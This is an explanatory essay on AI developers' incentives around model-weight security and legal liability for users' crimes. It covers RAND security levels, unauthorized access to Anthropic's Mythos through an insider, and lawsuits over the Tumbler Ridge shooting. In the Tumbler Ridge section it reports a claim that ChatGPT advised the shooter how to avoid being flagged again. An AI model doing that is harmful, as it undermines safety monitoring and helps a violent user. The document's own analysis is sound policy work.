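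A hypothetical developer faces a 10% chance of having its weights stolen. The theft would cost the developer $20 billion and everyone together, including the developer, $500 billion, roughly fifty times the damage done by NotPetya. The developer's expected loss is $2 billion, so it would spend at most about $0.74 billion on security. The public's expected loss is $50 billion, which would justify spending at most about $18 billion.

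The ceilings show the most that could be worth spending on security, and the best amount may be far lower. Finding that amount requires an assumption about how much spending reduces the chance of theft. The last two rows of the table use a simple formula from one of Gordon and Loeb's families, in which spending *z* billion dollars divides the chance of theft by 1 + 2*z*, so the first $500 million halves it.

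| | Counting only the developer's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $20 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss at a 10% chance | $2 billion | $50 billion |
| Ceiling on spending (37%) | $0.74 billion | $18 billion |
| Best spending in this example | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Remaining chance of theft | 5% | 1% |

The developer stops after spending $0.5 billion on security. Spending another $4 billion would reduce the chance of theft from 5% to 1%, which is worth $20 billion to society as a whole but only $0.8 billion to the developer.

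In this example, the public's loss is 25 times the developer's, but the public would want only nine times as much spending, because each further reduction in the risk of theft costs more than the last. Making security cheaper or more effective wouldn't close the gap, because under this formula a selfish developer leaves theft five times as likely as the public would want (five is the square root of 25), as long as the developer finds some spending worthwhile.

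The other family of formulas describes systems that are very expensive to protect when they are very vulnerable. A company with a very vulnerable system of this kind may do best to spend nothing on protecting it, since the money would hardly reduce the risk. In Gordon and Loeb's example, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if an attack would otherwise succeed between about 10% and 70% of the time. If the potential loss were 25 times as large, the same formula would justify spending even if an attack would otherwise succeed up to about 99% of the time.

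If protecting weights from the best state hackers is like this, a developer that counts only its own losses might sensibly defend against criminals but stop trying to keep out foreign intelligence services, even though the public, which has more to lose, would want it to keep trying.

#### Limits of the model

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national or public assets, or for catastrophic losses, so the right-hand column of the table goes beyond the model's intended use. They assumed a decision-maker who is indifferent between a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. Few people feel that way about catastrophes, and a cautious public would want to spend more than the table suggests.

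The 37% ceiling also depends on the chosen formulas and on the assumption that a company can buy security in small amounts. If one indivisible measure cost $1.9 billion and removed the whole $2 billion of expected loss, it would be worth buying, even at 95% of that loss. The model covers one threat in one period and leaves out disagreements between a company's managers and its head of security.

Nobody can estimate the inputs for frontier AI precisely either, and neither the 10% chance nor the $500 billion comes from data. But even without precise numbers, a developer that ignores losses to outsiders will underspend whenever more security would cost more than it saves the developer but less than it saves everyone combined. The shortfall would hardly matter if a cheap measure stopped nearly every thief, because the developer would buy it anyway. But the cost of stopping a thief depends mostly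 on who the thief is.

### RAND's five levels of security

Security specialists still use the scale from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could make progress towards stealing weights, ranging from ordinary computer break-ins to bribery and armed force. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods against real targets of some kind.

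RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each. The third column gives examples of the measures RAND lists. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Whom the developer can probably keep out | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and people who attack targets at random | Standard security products and basic access controls |
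| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Best practice throughout the company, with weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled staff | Tightly restricted access, checks on insiders and two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
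| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation of weights that aren't serving customers, and eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels describe which attackers a developer can expect to stop with a given set of measures, but they don't prescribe how much security it should have. A strong defence against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a weak defence against another, because a thief needs only one route to the weights. RAND judged that eight of the 38 methods of attack are probably beyond amateurs and criminals but within reach of states, so a company that plans only for criminals could leave itself open to all eight.

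Security becomes much harder and more expensive towards the top of the scale. The first two levels mostly involve routine security practices. At SL4, staff have to give up much convenience and speed. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the work could take years.

The experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The argument about markets depends on who is right. If SL3 is enough, developers might well pay for adequate protection for commercial reasons. If no system can stop the most capable states, extra spending will make little difference against them, and the public's best protection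 may be to limit what models can do. Underspending matters most if SL3 is not enough but stronger security would help.

RAND's attacker classes also date from before AI models could carry out long attacks alone. A criminal gang using a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, but without safeguards, might be able to do things that RAND thought only states could do, so a system that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer stop the attackers it was built for. Developers usually have the best models before anyone else and can use such models to find weaknesses in their own security, but this helps only if they fix what they find.

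#### Stealing the method instead of the model

A thief can also steal the ideas that make a model good. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to cover techniques and design know-how. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a year's worth of these ideas could therefore match a model with roughly a third of the computing it would otherwise need.

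Ideas are harder to guard than weights. A file of many terabytes takes time to copy and can stay on a few locked servers, whereas a good idea may fit into one conversation and is already in the heads of the people who use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an adversary could obtain such ideas, including through careless remarks at conferences. They define five security levels for ideas, which build on the levels for weights. The main defence is to divide information so that few people know everything, and the two highest levels may require government support.

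Stolen ideas are much less useful than stolen weights to someone who wants to attack soon. The thief would still have to train a model, which takes data, specialists and a great deal of computing power. A state or a large company can do that, but a terrorist group almost certainly can't. Theft of ideas therefore mainly increases the number of capable developers, some of which may be less careful about whom they serve.

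### Where developers stand

No developer's security level is public knowledge, so outsiders rely on estimates by people who know the companies. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have begun work on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own assessment.

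Thiergart also mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Under RAND's scale, a developer that allows this hasn't completed SL2.

Ladish had made a similar guess in February 2024, placing most developers between SL2 and SL3. The two guesses, made fifteen months apart, give no sign of rapid progress, though they are too few to establish a trend. Both speakers were well informed, but they also had an interest in drawing attention to the problem. Ladish was arguing for government involvement, and Thiergart was helping to lead a task force of about 40 people that wants American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. Both estimates are well over a year old, and developers may have improved a good deal since.

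Several companies have published policies that promise stronger protection for more capable models, but these promises don't guarantee that the weights are secure. RAND noted in 2024 that the policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from but didn't yet contain concrete plans for the security measures. A company can also rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Outsiders would need an independent inspection to know whether a company had reached the security level it promised.

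### The known thefts

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both companies have also given models away, so the leaks probably cost them less than a similar leak would cost a company that depends on revenue from hosted access.

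In the best-known incident of 2026, outsiders gained access to a model, but nobody is known to have taken its weights. *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, an article in The Decoder based on Bloomberg's reporting, says a small group from a private online chat channel got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners. The group used information leaked from another company and the access of one member, who worked either as an Anthropic contractor or for one.

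The group used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach several other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating. At the time of the report, there was no sign that the group had got beyond the contractor's environment or into Anthropic's own systems.

Anthropic could shut the group out once it learned of the access, because the weights stayed on computers that it or its partners controlled. It could not have done that if the weights had been stolen. Still, amateurs with one insider got past the restrictions on a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general sale, on the first day. Under RAND's security levels, only SL3 and above are meant to stop insiders, and SL3 also requires suppliers to be as secure as the developer. A developer that fails to control a contractor's access to a model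 may have similar trouble controlling access to the weights, although access to the weights should be much rarer.

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to obtain their model weights illegally, and how the companies protect them. Khanna warned that a theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity, and that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. Few cases of stolen weights are known, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

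The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none seems to have published a reply to Khanna since. A company might stay silent because a full answer could be embarrassing, or because a detailed account of its defences could help attackers, so silence doesn't show that it has something to hide. But silence leaves legislators and customers with little information beyond what developers volunteer.

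#### What the short record can show

A short list of known thefts could mean weights are well protected, or that thieves don't get caught. RAND reports that the most advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish guessed in 2024 that states had already stolen weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed, and a developer that discovers one has commercial reasons not to disclose it.

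The distillation campaigns, however, offer some indirect evidence that the big Chinese developers did not have the weights of the models they were copying. If Alibaba had already had Claude's weights, it could have privately generated all the answers that Anthropic accuses it of collecting through fraudulent accounts, without paying resellers or risking exposure. Chinese intelligence might have had the weights without sharing them, but it's reasonable to conclude that stealing the latest weights is hard enough to make millions of fake conversations worthwhile.

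### Do companies already guard their main asset?

A developer's model weights embody most of what it has spent on research, data and computing. People who trust the market therefore have a strong argument that a developer should invest in good security to avoid its own losses from theft, even if it ignores the losses to others.

Ladish accepts much of this. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024, with plans to double again, and no law seems to have forced that growth. He thought commercial incentives might take developers to SL3, and some to SL4, which would protect against most criminals. That is a considerable success for the market and an important difference from careless customer checks, where the developer has little of its own at stake.

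Organisations with strong reasons to protect valuable secrets have still lost them. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter after the United States had spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property. They got in through the less secure of the many companies that worked on the aircraft. In 2022 Lapsus$, a hacking group he describes as close to a bunch of teenagers, stole source code and information about graphics chips from Nvidia. Thiergart recalls that a Google engineer left with more than 500 documents on chip design, although many people regard Google as a leader in security.

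These examples show that an asset's value to its owner is a poor guide to how safe it is, partly because whatever makes it valuable also attracts more skilled thieves. They don't prove that the owners spent too little, because even a perfectly public-spirited company would accept some risk if eliminating it cost too much.

The market reply is weakest at SL5. Ladish guessed that this level would cost about a third of a developer's total budget and might take five years of research. For a hypothetical developer that spends $30 billion a year, a third is $10 billion. If that spending reduced the chance of theft from 10% to 1%, and the losses from a theft were the same as before, it would prevent $45 billion of expected loss to everyone but only $1.8 billion to the developer. The developer would pay for SL5 only if a theft would cost it more than about $111 billion.

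A company worth a trillion dollars could conceivably lose that much if a rival started selling its best model, and a developer that expected this could want SL5 for purely selfish reasons. It would have no such reason if it expected the thief to be a foreign army that wanted the model for attacks on power grids. Competitors that didn't pursue SL5 would also spend their $10 billion on better models. Ladish calls this a tragedy of the commons and doubts that developers will reach SL5 without heavy government involvement.

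Selling the model also conflicts with protecting it. A developer earns money by keeping weights in constant use on computers that customers can reach over the internet, and RAND said in 2024 that ready-made products couldn't defend such a system against a determined and capable state. RAND's plan for SL5, its highest security level, isolates weights completely except when they are serving customers, and calls for new hardware to protect them during that use. Thiergart lists whether a developer could run its model for customers at SL5 as an open research question. If it couldn't, the company would have to give up its business to reach SL5, and no loss it could plausibly suffer from theft would persuade it to do that.

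## When a developer is liable for a user's crime

Lawsuits are the most direct way to make a developer pay for harm to strangers. If victims of AI-assisted crimes could recover all their losses from the developer, it would have good reason to prevent misuse. But these victims face a difficulty that most injured people don't, because someone other than the developer deliberately hurt them.

Most such suits claim negligence, meaning that the developer caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Each American state has its own version of tort law, the law under which injured people sue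 for compensation, so similar suits can end differently.

### The steps of a negligence suit

Suppose a criminal uses a hosted model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because her doctors can't see her records. Her family sues the developer.

The family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. Companies generally have a duty not to injure people carelessly, including strangers, but judges have made exceptions for ordinary sales. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check that their customers hold driving licences. A judge who sees selling access to AI as another ordinary sale could dismiss the suit before a jury hears any evidence.

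If the suit survives, the family must prove that the developer breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care. Under a well-known test from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a drifting barge, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Skipping a $15,000 check that would remove $1 million of expected harm would fail this test. The test counts harm to everyone, so in principle it requires as much care as the public would want. In practice, juries hear a vaguer instruction about what a reasonably careful person would do, and they also consider what other companies do. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

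The family must also show that the developer's carelessness was a factual cause of the death, meaning that the missing precaution would have prevented the attack. The developer can reply that the attacker would have used a competitor's model or a free one, so lax competitors can weaken a suit against any developer. Courts sometimes relax this requirement when proof is hard to get. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 appeals court decision that allowed a finding of causation when a careless act had raised the risk of a particular kind of accident and an accident of that kind then happened.

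A deliberate crime complicates a claim against the developer most at the next step, proximate cause, which requires the carelessness and the harm to be connected closely enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. Judges often used to treat a later crime as breaking that connection. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that another person's misuse breaks it only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen the misuse. AI developers would struggle to argue that, because they publish long reports on how criminals might misuse their models. But foreseeability is flexible, and judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable when they merely think it unfair to make the defendant pay.

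Finally, the family must show a kind of damage that negligence law covers, which usually means death, injury or damage to property. Purely financial loss and distress count only in narrow circumstances, which matters for cyberattacks. A shop that loses a week's sales because an attack has disabled its payment company may have no claim in negligence, however large the loss.

If the family had a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the five steps, independent of the others, it would win about 3% of the time. Even a chance that small can change a developer's behaviour. In the hypothetical case of the $15,000 check, a selfish developer would run the check if victims had more than a 1.5% chance of recovering their whole loss. For a $100,000 precaution against the same harm, that chance would have to exceed 10%. Weak liability can therefore give developers a reason to take cheap precautions, at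 least against harms they could afford to compensate.

### A customer, a thief and a downloader

The family's prospects also depend on how the attacker got the model.

| | Paying customer | Thief of the weights | Person who downloaded an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible carelessness | Weak screening or ignored warnings | Weak security | Releasing a dangerous model |
| Who has records of the attack | The developer | The attacker | The attacker |
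| A likely defence | The requests looked honest | No reasonable security would have stopped this thief | The release helped many honest people, and similar models were available |

A lawsuit against a developer is most likely to succeed when a paying customer committed the crime, because the developer's records can show what the customer asked for and whether anyone noticed. Those records can also help the developer. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the attackers posed as a security firm, and a jury might decide that a careful company could have believed them. That defence would be harder to use now that Anthropic and OpenAI require proof of identity for security work of this kind on their strongest models.

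Liability seems harder to establish when weights are stolen, since the developer is a victim too, but courts have sometimes held the owners of dangerous things responsible for guarding them. Ramakrishnan points to a 2008 decision in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised a duty to protect anthrax from theft and criminal use. The family would then have to prove that the developer's security was unreasonably weak. It might succeed if researchers kept weights on their laptops, but probably not if a foreign intelligence service had made the theft a top priority.

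A jury is unlikely to demand security that no company has. In the earlier example of SL5, RAND's highest security level, a developer could prevent $45 billion of expected loss by spending $10 billion, so the *Carroll Towing* test would require the spending. But if no competitor had reached SL5 either, few juries would call the developer careless for stopping at SL3. Negligence suits encourage companies to match the rest of the industry's security, which doesn't help much when the whole industry spends too little.

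The developer of an open-weight model may have been careless in deciding to release it. If the victims can't prove that the attacker used that model, the riskier form of release makes the developer safer in court. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly offsets this perverse incentive, because a jury can blame a developer for choosing an open release without good reason. But a jury can do that only if the victims can identify the model, and they may also find it hard to collect damages from a foreign developer such as Moonshot.

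### Fertiliser, guns and social media

American courts have already considered whether suppliers of useful but dangerous products are liable when those products are used for mass murder. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York, the Port Authority, which owned the buildings, sued fertiliser manufacturers, arguing that they should have made their products harder to turn into explosives. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that the manufacturers had no duty to prevent such misuse and that the terrorists' actions had broken the causal chain.

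Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, also lost their lawsuit. They claimed ICI Explosives had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate as ordinary fertiliser. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI* (1998), another appeals court held that the company couldn't have foreseen the bombing.

An AI developer couldn't confidently rely on these decisions. Fertiliser manufacturers sell through dealers and rarely know who the final buyer is, whereas the provider of a hosted model can see each request and refuse it. Developers also publish reports of criminals and spies misusing their models, so they know it happens. An open-weight developer is more like a fertiliser manufacturer, since it can't track the model after release. But it chose to give up that control, and it may have tested the model for the kind of misuse that followed.

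Gun makers have more protection, because in 2005 Congress passed a law that blocks most suits against gun manufacturers and dealers over crimes committed with their products. Exceptions include suits against a seller that supplies a gun to someone it knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it, and suits against a company that knowingly breaks the laws on gun sales.

Mexico tried to use the exception for illegal sales, accusing American gun companies of helping dealers who supplied Mexican cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies aided and abetted illegal sales. It was not enough to allege that the companies knew some dealers were breaking the law and did little about it.

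The Court had reached a similar result in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting supporters of Islamic State use their services. The justices unanimously ruled that the companies had not knowingly given substantial help to the attack. The companies had offered Islamic State the same service as everyone else and failed to remove the group.

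Neither Supreme Court decision settles a negligence suit against an AI developer, because both concerned aiding and abetting, which requires knowing help, and negligence requires only carelessness. The gun law doesn't cover AI. But these cases suggest that courts are reluctant to hold a supplier liable merely because it knows that some of its many customers are criminals.

The case for liability is stronger when a developer has reason to think a particular customer is dangerous. Even the gun law doesn't protect a dealer that sells a gun to such a person, and a hosted AI provider often has far more information about a customer than a gun dealer does. The comparison with social media is also imperfect, because Twitter mostly carried messages its users had written, while an AI model may write the malicious program itself and even run the attack.

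### The suits over Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors and victims' families then sued OpenAI in California. Their litigation is the main current test of when a developer is liable for a user's crime.

The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the shooting. They say that an internal safety team recommended telling the police, but company leaders overruled it and closed the account instead. The shooter then opened another account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) also reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the claim that the people making these decisions didn't prioritise safety. He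 also denied that the executive blamed in the suits was involved in the original decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised for the failure to report the account.

British Columbia has also sued, partly to recover the cost of a new school. The province's suit makes eight claims, including negligence, and follows 37 other suits over the shooting, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the shooter's chats did not meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat.

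In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argue that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On 3 December the judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, with limited redactions for material such as instructions for making weapons, because OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy (CityNews, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). That ruling concerned only public access to the conversations, and no court seems to have decided yet whether OpenAI was negligent.

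If OpenAI's own reviewers did warn about this particular person, the plaintiffs have a much stronger case on foreseeability than the victims of the fertiliser bombings had. It is less certain that OpenAI had a duty to act, because people usually have no legal duty to report a danger they did not create. California made an exception in *Tarasoff* (1976), which requires therapists to take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. The plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that an AI company's relationship with its users is similar enough to a therapist's with patients, or that ChatGPT itself made the danger worse.

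Factual cause may be even harder to prove. The plaintiffs must show that the police would have prevented the shooting if OpenAI had called them, or that the shooter would not have attacked without ChatGPT. The second account may help them somewhat. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* repeats a claim by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to avoid being flagged again.

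People commit mass shootings without AI, so we can learn little from the case about who should pay when an attack is possible only with a frontier model. But it may show whether a developer that has identified a dangerous customer must do more than close one account.

Other suits concern suicide or delusion. In a case filed in December 2025, First County Bank claims that ChatGPT led a psychotic man to kill his mother by encouraging his false belief that she was plotting against him. In 2025, a federal court refused to dismiss the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, and treated the chatbot as a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not reach a jury. Ramakrishnan lists more than a dozen suits against AI developers, none of them brought by the victim of a user's cyberattack.

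### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Some legal scholars want strict liability for AI developers, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. Victims would not have to prove what precautions a developer should have taken, which they may be unable to do without the developer's own experts. Developers would also have to pay for harm that no known precaution could have prevented, which would give them a reason to invent better precautions or delay a release.

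Ramakrishnan objects that a general rule of this kind would reach much too far. He imagines one model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a digital wallet, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more people. Strict liability would make both developers pay for the harm, although they sold good teaching and efficient email.

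His deeper objection is that a developer that pays for all the harm but collects only some of the benefit will withhold useful abilities. For example, when a model helps an engineer repair a power company's software, the company's customers benefit but pay the developer nothing for it. The next table shows the problem with hypothetical numbers, in millions of dollars. It assumes that no reasonable precaution would reduce the harm further.

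| | Widely useful ability | Rarely useful ability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit before any damages | 10 | 10 |
| Benefit to everyone else | 100 | 5 |
| Expected harm from misuse | 30 | 30 |
| Total for society | +80 | −15 |
| Developer's result under strict liability | −20, so it withholds the ability | −20, so it withholds the ability |
| Developer's result if courts find no negligence | +10, so it offers the ability | +10, so it offers the ability |

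Strict liability leads to the right outcome for the rarely useful ability but not for the widely useful one. Negligence law can lead to the right outcome for both, but only if courts treat offering the rarely useful ability as careless in itself.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, doubts that courts would ask whether a developer should have released a model at all. He thinks a negligence suit examines only whether the developer took enough precautions. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can and do ask the broader question. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury would be unlikely to sympathise with a developer that released a model while admitting that it couldn't control a serious danger.

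Supporters of strict liability also propose that the government subsidise the benefits for which developers aren't rewarded. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general subsidy wouldn't affect a developer's decision about a particular request. If a user asks for code that is probably harmless but might help a criminal, the developer still saves money by refusing. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of request would change the developer's decision, and no government could run such a scheme for everything a general-purpose model does.

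Strict liability could be limited to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. The case for it is strongest there, because few people need such an ability and developers could give it only to vetted biologists. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary would be hard to draw in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw helps both attackers and defenders. Courts have also generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to companies that sell dangerous items. Under one influential summary of American law, an activity can't count as abnormally dangerous once it is in common use. As more developers release powerful models, it would get harder to argue in court that the models are abnormally dangerous, even if they became more dangerous.

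Ramakrishnan's concern about lost benefits is convincing for ordinary programming help, but much less so for help designing pathogens. He is more confident than the evidence supports that juries would tell the two apart, since no jury seems to have tried a misuse case against a frontier developer. Under a negligence rule, careful developers also have no legal duty to compensate victims, who may have no one else to pay them.

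### Stored weights, free models and the new European rules

Product liability, the body of law on defective products, makes some claims easier than ordinary negligence does. In the United States it applies to products that a company sells or distributes commercially. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

A thief's victims would probably get no help from product liability, because the developer never sold or distributed the stolen copy. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap when spies intercept weights being sent to a government laboratory, and when a dishonest employee of an outside testing organisation steals a model. It is less clear whether product liability covers open-weight releases. If a company gives a model away to promote its business, a court might call that commercial distribution. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, which served partly as advertising, probably fits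 that description. A university that released a model purely for research probably wouldn't be covered. Negligence applies to all these cases, which is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers it as the foundation of AI liability.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people were entitled to expect, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

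The directive also limits a common defence by preventing a manufacturer from reducing its liability merely because another person's act contributed to the damage. That could help someone injured in an AI-assisted crime, but the victim would still have to persuade a court that a model is defective when it follows a criminal's instructions. A court might find a defect if the model had no working safeguards, but might not if a skilled attacker used deception to get past working ones.

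Other victims will get nothing from the new rules. Only individuals can claim, and they can't recover for property used solely for work. A company that loses its factory to a cyberattack would have to rely on other laws. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and a manufacturer isn't liable if it shows that it never put the product on the market. If a thief stole an unreleased model and used it to cause harm, the victims would therefore face much the same gap as in the United States.

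### The risk of knowing too much

Liability is supposed to make companies more careful, but it can also discourage them from learning about danger. If a developer tests a model and finds that it helps criminals, a plaintiff may later use the test report to show a jury that the developer knew about the risk. That report, which would not exist if the developer had skipped the test, makes the suit easier to win and can increase the damages.

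Companies in other industries are also tempted not to look for evidence against themselves, but regulators often force makers of drugs, chemicals and cars to test their products and report problems. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because outsiders rely heavily on developers to discover what frontier models can do. Much of the expertise is inside a few companies, and many independent testers used to work for them. Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem. Victims would no longer need evidence of carelessness, but they would still need evidence that the model had caused the harm, so a developer would still have a reason not to look for that evidence.

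If courts punish developers mainly for what they noticed, some will monitor their users less. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the plaintiffs' best evidence is that OpenAI's own system and staff noticed the shooter. A company that had never looked would have had no warning to ignore, although a jury might also consider its failure to look careless.

However, lawsuits also reveal information that companies would rather keep private. A judge has ordered OpenAI to make the shooter's conversations public. In another suit, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, has alleged that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into one week. Ramakrishnan accepts that plaintiffs' investigations can expose dangerous conduct. But these investigations usually begin after someone has been hurt, and a settlement may end them before much becomes public.

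He suggests that legislators could discourage developers from staying silent about risks. A developer that lost a suit might owe extra damages if it hadn't tried to discover and disclose the harm, or hadn't let independent experts look for such risks. Another proposal would penalise a developer after a catastrophe for failing to use a precaution that a comparable company already used. That would give a careful company's competitors a reason to copy it, reversing the usual competitive pressure. But developers might then press each other not to introduce expensive precautions.

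Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says that such capabilities are emerging, and that the law should also require developers to investigate risks before anyone gets hurt.

### Bills that widen or narrow liability

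The federal AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. Illinois's SB 3502 would also set rules for product liability suits against developers, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3502* (2026) records no action since February, when the bill was in a Senate committee. California has passed a law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm it caused, but this does little for plaintiffs in misuse cases, because the developer will blame the person who misused the system.

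Another Illinois bill, *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). The protection would end if the federal government adopted overlapping rules, according to BillTrack50. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, which usually means a bill has stalled.

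SB 3444 would remove liability for negligence where the harm is greatest. A developer that carelessly helped a user kill one person could still be sued, but one that carelessly helped a user kill hundreds might not be, as long as it had published the required documents. Supporters could reply that published safety plans are worth more than the chance to sue a company that couldn't pay for such a disaster anyway, but that argument would be stronger if the bill made protection depend on how well the plans worked.

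Illinois did enact a different law, SB 315, in July. From 2028, it will require large developers to have yearly independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Victims can't sue under the law (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*), but it may still help them, because courts often treat the breach of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, and an audit creates a record whether or not the developer wants one.

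Dean Ball proposed a more demanding exchange in a 2025 paper, before he joined OpenAI. Private organisations, authorised and supervised by the government, would certify frontier developers that chose to take part, and certification would protect those developers from tort suits over customers' misuse. Ball doubts that courts are the right place to set safety standards for such a general technology, because judges and juries would set them case by case, after the harm and differently in each state.

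He has a point about uncertainty. A developer deciding today how closely to watch its users can't predict whether a court will compare it to a fertiliser manufacturer, a social network or a therapist. But his proposal would replace that uncertainty with trust in the certifiers. Developers who could choose among competing certifiers would have a reason to choose a lenient one, and the government would have to be willing to close that certifier down.

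## Damage larger than the developer can pay

Even if courts made a developer pay for every crime its model helped to cause, the developer would have a reason to underspend on safeguards, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be judgment-proof if it owed trillions.

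### How limited assets weaken the threat of a lawsuit

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that carries $100,000 in liability the same as one that carries $30,000, because they lose everything either way.

Let *D* be the damage from a disaster, *W* the assets a company can lose, and *p*(*x*) the chance of the disaster when the company spends *x* on care. The public would want the company to choose the *x* that makes this total as small as possible:

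*x* + *p*(*x*) × *D*

A company that looks only at its own costs minimises a different total, in which min(*D*, *W*) means the smaller of the two amounts:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*D*, *W*)

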